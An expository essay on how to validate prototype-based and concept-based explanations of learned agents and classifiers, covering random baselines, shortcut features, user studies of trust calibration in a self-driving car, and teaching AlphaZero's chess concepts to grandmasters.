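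These rates come from small samples of English sentences, and the calculation treats the prototypes as independent, although they share an encoder. The rates for agents could be much higher. In the four-key task, 340 of the 405 steps are in waiting rooms, so ten random states would include eight or nine from waiting rooms on average, and almost every random set would have an obvious pattern. A researcher therefore has to measure the rate in their own environment and check whether the prototype's pictures share something that random sets do not.

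### Why a trained prototype is not a random direction

This argument is weaker against ConSpec's prototypes. ConSpec trains them to separate successes from failures, whereas nobody trained BERT's neurons, let alone the random directions, to mark a particular kind of sentence. Four meaningless prototypes would be unlikely to match four different keys by chance. The flat-object prototype also continued to work after the changes of colour and room.

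The size of the match scores also helps distinguish a learned prototype from a random vector. The cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed vector of $n$ numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is about 0.03 for ConSpec's grid-world vectors, which have 1,010 numbers, and 0.1 for its 3D ones, which have 100. The cut-off of 0.6 is therefore 19 standard deviations above the average for the grid-world vectors and 6 for the 3D ones, so a random vector would practically never reach it. Readers who see only pictures of the matching states, without their scores, cannot tell whether the matches are this strong.

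The defence covers only prototypes that ended up separating successes from failures. Sun and colleagues don't report how well the prototypes they didn't describe separate the two, so some of those may do little better than random vectors.

Even a good separation may be partly accidental, because ConSpec fits a large encoder to at most 32 stored episodes per prototype. A researcher could test for this by shuffling the success and failure labels and training new prototypes on the same episodes. If the new prototypes' best matches looked just as orderly, the order would not be evidence of a key event. This is a stricter test than comparing with random vectors, since prototypes trained on shuffled labels may also score above 0.6.

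The defence is also weaker for the exact name than for the prototype as a whole. Every object picked up in a successful OrangeTree episode is flat, so taking the pictures from successful episodes guarantees that they show flat objects. The evidence that round objects score low is only indirect, because it assumes that the training worked.

### Similar vectors, different pictures

Best-matching states can also mislead when the prototype has a clear role. For example, the bird classifier ProtoPNet explains its answers with matching patches. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that these explanations work only if patches with similar vectors look similar to people, and vice versa. They found failures in both directions.

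In a first experiment, researchers took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise that people can't see, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. They computed the noise to make a prototype match an obviously wrong part of the photograph. In one photograph, the match for the prototype of a bird's head moved from the head to the stomach, and its similarity score rose. They then tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one version of the network and 93.0 per cent with another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

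Nobody computes noise to fool ConSpec, so this experiment mainly shows how weakly the vectors can correspond to what people see. The second experiment is closer to what could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. The matches looked sensible on compressed photographs, but on uncompressed versions of the same photographs the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy fell from 80–82 per cent to 45–50 per cent. The network had partly learned to recognise traces of compression, and the pictures of matching patches did not reveal this.

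Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, mostly solved the problem. Accuracy was then about 75 per cent on compressed photographs and 76–78 per cent on the originals, and the similarity scores varied much less. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

A similar trace could easily arise in an Atari game such as Pong, which displays the score and where ConSpec treats the highest-scoring episodes as successes. If the score stays in the frame, a prototype that matched high scores would separate successes from failures very well. Someone looking at its best matches would probably describe the position of the ball rather than the score.

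Unlike the traces of JPEG compression, some traces are easy to see in the pictures. Elhadri and colleagues describe a prototype network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes represented coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions.

Elhadri and colleagues also call cosine similarity unreliable and point out that nobody can say exactly what a similarity score measures. ConSpec largely avoids arbitrary scaling, but it is still unclear what its scores mean. Because ConSpec is trained to separate successes from failures, a match score is more like a classifier's confidence than a degree of resemblance. If a black table scores 0.9 and a red box 0.7, it doesn't follow that the table is flatter or looks more like the prototype.

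### Good explanations of untrained networks

A simple way to test a method of explanation is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way. These split a network's activity into many features. The paper applied them to language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of the same models with random parameters. A separate language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts activated the feature.

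In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control where Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time. Text has a lot of structure, and random layers seem to preserve much of it, so an autoencoder can find features that are easy to describe even when the network has learned nothing.

However, the trained networks had more interesting features. Those in the later layers were less tied to single words, while most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are insufficient, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. The scores also distinguished trained networks from random ones better in the smallest models. An earlier study they cite, of models trained on chess games, found much more meaningful structure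 in trained networks than in random ones. The problem may therefore be milder for agents that play games, but nobody appears to have compared prototypes from trained and random networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts in the model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

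One of these partly random versions could still learn a good deal, even though each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A vector can meet this requirement and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is a very strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The versions with completely fixed parts are therefore a stricter test.

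Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to count how many the autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two set-ups, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Reproducing the data well is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

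The stop-gradient test of ConSpec resembles these comparisons because it presumably left the prototypes at their random starting values. Sun and colleagues did not publish the states that best matched those prototypes, so readers can't tell whether the matches would have looked meaningless.

### Interpretations that no experiment could refute

Researchers who explain game-playing agents have made similar mistakes with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what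 experiment could disprove this.

They suggest writing each claim in three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what the agent does as a result. They then tested three such claims by changing the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at such gaps. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored them, the highlighting did not simply follow the gap.

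The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. After watching the agent play, Atrey and colleagues thought the map highlighted enemies more strongly when they were close. In 1,000 frames, however, the highlighting had at best a very weak relation with distance, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. The map also highlighted the displayed score. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the agent did worse, but the highlighting of the score stayed nearly the same. The map therefore did not show how the agent's use of the score had changed.

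Every state has a match score, so it is easy to make testable claims about prototypes. For example, an afternoon of testing could refute the claim that the score exceeds 0.6 after the agent picks up a flat object and stays below 0.6 after it picks up a round one. The claim that the agent understands that it will need something to stand on is as hard to refute as the claim about the diver.

### Checking the flat-object prototype

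Each of these failures suggests a check. The table shows which checks Sun and colleagues report for the flat-object prototype.

| Check | What it could reveal | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random vectors and an untrained encoder | Any vector gives an equally orderly display | No |
| Have people name the pictures without knowing their source | The name comes from the researcher's expectations | No |
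| Look at states with low and middling scores | The name is too broad, or fits only the top matches | No |
| Use other levels | The name holds only in the training levels | Partly: black objects and a recoloured room |
| Use episodes from other policies | The pattern comes from the agent's habits | No |
| Change one property at a time | The prototype matches a companion of the named property | Partly: colour, but not shape |
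| Repeat the training | The prototype appears in only some runs | Ten runs, but only their rewards |

For the first two checks, a researcher could mix the displays for eight trained prototypes with displays for eight random vectors and show them to people who don't know which is which. Asking these people only whether they see a pattern in each display would be too weak a test. If they saw one in all eight trained displays and in five of the random ones, a difference at least that large in favour of the trained prototypes would arise by chance about one time in ten. A better test would ask them to name each pattern they see, then have other people use the names to predict which new states score high, since a name for an imagined pattern should predict badly.

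Those new states should cover the whole range of scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) measures how well a description correlates with a neuron's activation over all inputs. This suits prototypes well because a simulator can supply thousands of scored states. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) includes a related check that scores descriptions only on randomly chosen text. According to the paper, this probably underrates features that are rarely active. A prototype that marks one moment in 65 steps would have the same problem, so a researcher should draw equal numbers of states from each band of scores.

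Episodes from an agent that moves at random would be useful for the flat-object prototype because they would include many pickups of balls and jacks, a mistake that a trained agent rarely makes.

To test shape, a researcher could add a drum with round sides and a flat top, which the agent can stand on, and a ball of the same size and colour. A high score for the drum and a low one for the ball would support "flat" much better than testing another colour of box would. The edit should change as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues warn that a change such as moving the agent to a new position can unintentionally alter other relevant things. Editing a network's internal activity instead can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

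Repeating the training matters because, as Elhadri and colleagues report, prototype networks for images often learn different prototypes in different runs. The vectors from two runs of ConSpec can't be compared directly, because each run has its own latent space. A researcher can instead score the same recorded episodes with both sets of prototypes and count how often two prototypes peak within a few steps of each other. If a flat-object prototype appeared in nine of ten runs, it would be hard to dismiss as chance. If it appeared in only two, the agents in the other eight must have relied on something else to learn the task.

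The easiest missing check is to score new failed episodes in which the agent picked up a ball, and to report those scores beside the ones for boxes and tables. This needs no new training or editing.

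## What people learn about agents from prototype states

A person who reads a prototype correctly may still gain little from it. The possible gains are a feeling of understanding, better predictions of what the agent will do, and knowledge the person can use without the agent. A questionnaire can measure the feeling of understanding. To measure prediction, a researcher has to hide what the agent does next and ask people to guess it. To measure usable knowledge, the researcher has to ask people to do the task themselves, on cases they haven't seen.

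A person can make one of these gains without the others. A safety driver may feel sure that a car brakes because of a traffic cone and be wrong, or may correctly predict that it will brake without knowing why. Sun and colleagues do not report testing ConSpec for any of the three gains, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, a racing game, a self-driving car and chess.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

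The largest of these studies, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), is about image classifiers, not agents. It showed 950 people, recruited online, explanations of a network's guesses about photographs. Two of the four kinds of explanation used prototypes. One came from ProtoPNet and the other from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the picture contains a match. Both networks classified birds, and Kim and colleagues left out the species names so that nobody could rely on knowing them.

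In one task, people saw a single guess with its explanation and judged whether the guess was right. In the other, they saw four guesses about the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the right one.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong guesses that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the right guess out of four (chance is 25%) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

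People believed more than half of the wrong guesses. With ProtoTree, they believed the wrong guesses almost as often as the right ones. They answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple example of a decision tree correctly, so this wasn't because they misunderstood decision trees.

Kim and colleagues call people's belief in wrong guesses confirmation bias. They had no group that saw the guesses without explanations, because with the species names removed, such a group would have had no basis for judging them. The results therefore show that the explanations didn't protect people from believing wrong guesses, but not how much of that belief the explanations caused.

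People also rated their own understanding on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. The average over all the methods was 3.7 after they read how the method worked, 3.8 after they did the task, and 3.5 after they learned their scores, which were poor. They said they would choose a network without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 per cent for low-risk uses and 10.9 per cent for high-risk ones.

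Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each match looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings were practically unrelated to the network's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

Kim and colleagues found no significant relation for ProtoPNet either, but this result is much less clear and is only weak evidence for or against one. The rank correlations were −0.25 in the task with four guesses and −0.52 in the other. The researchers treat a negative value as a sign of agreement, presumably because they gave the most similar prototype rank 1. The p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match what ten data points would give, and with so few points even fairly good agreement can fail to reach significance.

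*Analyzing HIVE Flaws and Part-Prototype Models* criticizes the questions HIVE asks. People's numerical ratings of something as vague as similarity differ a lot, and HIVE has people rate each prototype separately although some parts of an explanation make sense only together. HIVE also doesn't follow the steps by which the network reaches its answer. With ProtoTree, for instance, people made only the last two of up to ten decisions. The first problem applies mainly to the similarity ratings, because picking one guess out of four requires no rating. The other two problems could have affected both tasks.

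Other networks might have given better results. *Human Understanding of AI Decisions* (escholar, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to predict the decisions of several prototype-based image classifiers from the explanations each classifier gave. Their accuracy depended on the classifier, and they had particular difficulty with ProtoPool.

### Knowing when to trust a driving agent

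PW-Net's prototypes should be easier to read than ProtoPNet's, because people choose them and there are only a few. In a user study, Kenny and colleagues found that PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than either standard explanation methods or no explanation.

Trust is well calibrated if people rely on the agent when it will do well and not when it will fail. Suppose an agent fails on 30 of 100 tracks. Someone who trusts it on every track is right 70 times. Someone who trusts it on 65 of the 70 tracks where it succeeds and 10 of the 30 where it fails is right 85 times, despite trusting it less often. The calibration result is therefore about how well people predict the agent's performance, not just how much they trust it.

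The comparison with other explanations also matters, since any explanation might make people pay closer attention. However, each of PW-Net's prototypes in Car Racing is a picture that a person chose to represent a named action, such as turning left, so the names may have helped as much as the pictures. Showing one group the names and similarity scores without the pictures would separate the two effects.

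### Named concepts in a self-driving car

Kenny's next system, CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), explains a self-driving car's behavior with named concepts such as "close to cyclist" instead of pictures. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the final paper in September 2026. The developers work at MIT and at Motional, a company that makes self-driving cars.

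The car's software chooses a path using a neural network called the planner. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and turns its encoding of the scene into one activation per concept. The last part of the planner then has to use these activations to choose a path. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) reports that the developers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the developers, reports that adding CW-Net changed driving ability by less than 1 per cent.

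In the first of two road-test cases that Tomov describes, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, and the planner was apparently reacting to it, although no such vehicle existed. The display corrected the driver's mistaken belief, and a driver who trusted it could have predicted that removing the cone would make no difference.

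In the second case, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the activation for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), the car had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up this experimental planner to receive the information. A backup braking system was overriding the planner's unsafe paths.

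The driver was right to be careful, but couldn't have worked out the cause from the display alone. The activation might also have been low if the planner had been responding to the cyclist through some other concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". Only a later analysis established what had happened.

### Whether the concepts cause the driving

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations *causally faithful* because the planner can act only on the concepts, and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case shows that this is too strong, since a backup system braked and no concept was involved. The claim can hold only for the path the planner chooses, not for everything the car does. It also doesn't hold for every version of CW-Net, because in one of the preprint's three cases, which involved parked cars, the concepts lay outside the part of the network that determined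 the path.

Even where the concepts determine the path, the design guarantees only that an activation affects the car's plan, not that the concept's name is right. If a unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" also responded to parked trailers, it would affect the path just as much, but its name would mislead people whenever a trailer was there. The Rundown notes that the published validation results include errors in recognising concepts.

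Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation but tested CW-Net's only indirectly. A direct test would keep the scene the same, set the stopped-vehicle activation to zero, and check whether the planner still produced a plan to stop. A further test, of whether the activation is correctly named, would put a real stopped vehicle in the car's path, then remove it, and check whether the activation rose and fell accordingly.

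### Predicting the car

The Rundown also describes two online studies in which people predicted the car's behaviour. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. The other, with 99 people who passed attention checks, compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering. The concepts helped people make better predictions, including in surprising events.

This is good evidence that people's predictions improved, because the researchers tested this directly and the comparison group also had something useful to look at. The reason for the improvement is less certain. A display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" gives information about the road as well as the planner, and anyone who knows that a vehicle has stopped ahead can predict that a car will brake. Also, a person was driving the car in the recordings made on public roads, not CW-Net. To find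 out whether people had learned anything about this planner, a researcher could show another group the true, human-labelled concepts for each scene. If people had learned about the planner, its own activations should help them more than the true concepts do, specifically in scenes where the planner gets something wrong.

The evidence that CW-Net helps in a moving car is limited, and nobody has shown that it prevents crashes. The tests covered one type of planner in a small number of situations, and drivers needed time to make sense of the probabilities on the display.

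### Finding chess ideas in AlphaZero

People can get better at predicting what a car will do, or at judging when to trust an agent, without becoming better drivers. The clearest attempt to pass on usable knowledge comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in its network that the best human players don't have, and to teach those ideas to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). A journal version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

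AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out many lines of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that a direction in the network's latent space represents it. For a given position, they took the line AlphaZero preferred and some clearly worse lines that its search had also explored. They then looked for the vector $v$ that solves

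$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the encoding of the position $t$ steps into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ is the same for a worse line. The first part keeps the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$ small, which sets most entries to zero. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best answer.

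Suppose each encoding had only two numbers, with (3, 1) and (4, 2) along the preferred line and (1, 2) and (2, 2) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0) scores the preferred line higher at both steps, 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step, where it scores the preferred line 1 against 2. As printed, the formula also allows a useless solution, since a vector of zeros satisfies every condition and has the smallest possible sum. The working version presumably requires some minimum gap between the scores.

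Like ConSpec, this method contrasts better sequences with worse ones. But it uses AlphaZero's preferences instead of who won to determine which sequences are better, and it compares them at every step instead of only at their best match.

Schut and colleagues tested the approach on strategic themes that chess players already know. Adding a theme's vector to AlphaZero's activations made it solve more puzzles on that theme, at least when the vector had predicted the theme well on new positions. Such vectors can therefore affect the choice of move, but the test didn't include any of the newly discovered concepts.

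### Two filters

To look for advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where the final AlphaZero chose a different move from an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower, a large gap at that level of play. They then filtered the resulting vectors twice.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. It was trained to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

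Schut and colleagues then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They encoded 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the directions found in AlphaZero's games could reproduce its vector more accurately than those found in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

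AlphaZero's network produced both sets of encodings, so a high score on the novelty filter means only that a direction is less typical of positions from human games. A grandmaster might still know the idea well but rarely get to use it.

### From a vector to a chess position

For a concept visible in a single position, the selection rule resembles the search for best-matching states. Schut and colleagues scored a set of positions by $v \cdot z$ and took the top 2.5 per cent, which would be 750 out of 30,000. The concepts they taught to grandmasters were about plans and needed a different rule, under which a position qualified only if AlphaZero's preferred line scored at least as high on $v$ as a worse line at every step.

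Many positions could pass this rule by accident. If a line had five steps and a random vector were equally likely to favour either line at each step, independently, about one position in 32 would pass. To check for this, Schut and colleagues trained comparison student networks on positions selected with random vectors, and these students learned the concept more slowly.

The set of positions for the grandmasters also excluded those with a known theoretical solution and those where AlphaZero's evaluation seemed unreliable. The remaining positions are called prototypes, meaning real examples. Each one came with AlphaZero's continuation, because nobody could see the plan without it.

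In one of these positions, White seems to be attacking on the king's side, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1, so that it can then move to c4 and join the other pieces on the queen's side. This is the only way for White to keep an advantage. The grandmaster who analysed the position missed the queen move and chose the capture.

### The grandmasters' scores

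The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first spent two hours choosing moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They had an hour to study AlphaZero's continuations for the same positions, then spent two hours on new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's written reasoning wasn't wrong.

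Schut and colleagues published the scores without names, as percentages. The counts below follow from the number of positions.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though the fourth by only one position. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16, so the improvement could be due to chance, but that isn't very likely.

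It's harder to say what the grandmasters learned. None of them studied positions unrelated to the concepts, so there is no comparison group like the one for the student networks. AlphaZero often chooses slow improvements over forcing moves, and after an hour studying its analysis, a grandmaster might choose quieter moves in general without having learned any particular concept. The second set of test positions may also have been easier than the first. Having some grandmasters study positions selected with random vectors, and swapping the two test sets for half of the players, would deal with both problems.

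One case suggests that a grandmaster learned something specific. In a position from the first round, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after a black pawn attacks it by advancing to h6. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour helps because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move "clever" and correctly explained its point. This player found none of the four moves for the concept in the first round, but two of four in the last. One of the two was another bishop move, meant to force a black rook onto a passive square before White starts play elsewhere.

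Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a different concept at the start and then missed one in the last round. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes for that round but decided against it. They described many of the ideas as interesting or new, but this doesn't show that they could find similar ideas themselves.

The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as good chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero gives up its last winning chances and forces the draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the wrong move in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for a human opponent to make a mistake. AlphaZero is so strong that its moves are usually worth copying, so the study probably measured usable knowledge as well as prediction. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters went on to play better.

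### Showing examples or giving names

CW-Net names its concepts, so people don't have to guess what a set of pictures has in common, which is the step where false patterns arise. But someone has to choose the concepts in advance and label a very large number of scenes. If the car reacts to something outside those concepts, the display can't show it and may show a misleading concept instead.

The concepts in the chess study had no names. Schut and colleagues tried to describe them by linking them to known concepts, and found that the concept behind the bishop moves was strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the network contained 29 per cent of all possible links, so a player learns little from any single link. Examples seem most useful when, as here, people know the subject well enough to understand an example but have no word for what it shows.

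Kenny and colleagues compared PW-Net with other explanations of the same agent, while the 99-person study compared CW-Net with information about speed and steering. None of these studies gave one group pictures and another group names for the same agent, so the move from PW-Net to CW-Net isn't evidence that names work better than examples.

OrangeTree would be an easy place to test this. One group could see the eight states that best match the flat-object prototype, a second could see only the words "has picked up a flat object", and a third could see eight random states from the same episodes. All three groups would then watch the first half of new episodes, including failures, and predict whether the agent will reach the orange. The test should include some episodes where the name is wrong, for example because the prototype responds to the ball that the agent left on the floor. People could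 notice the ball in the best-matching states, but the name alone would give them no reason to think of it.
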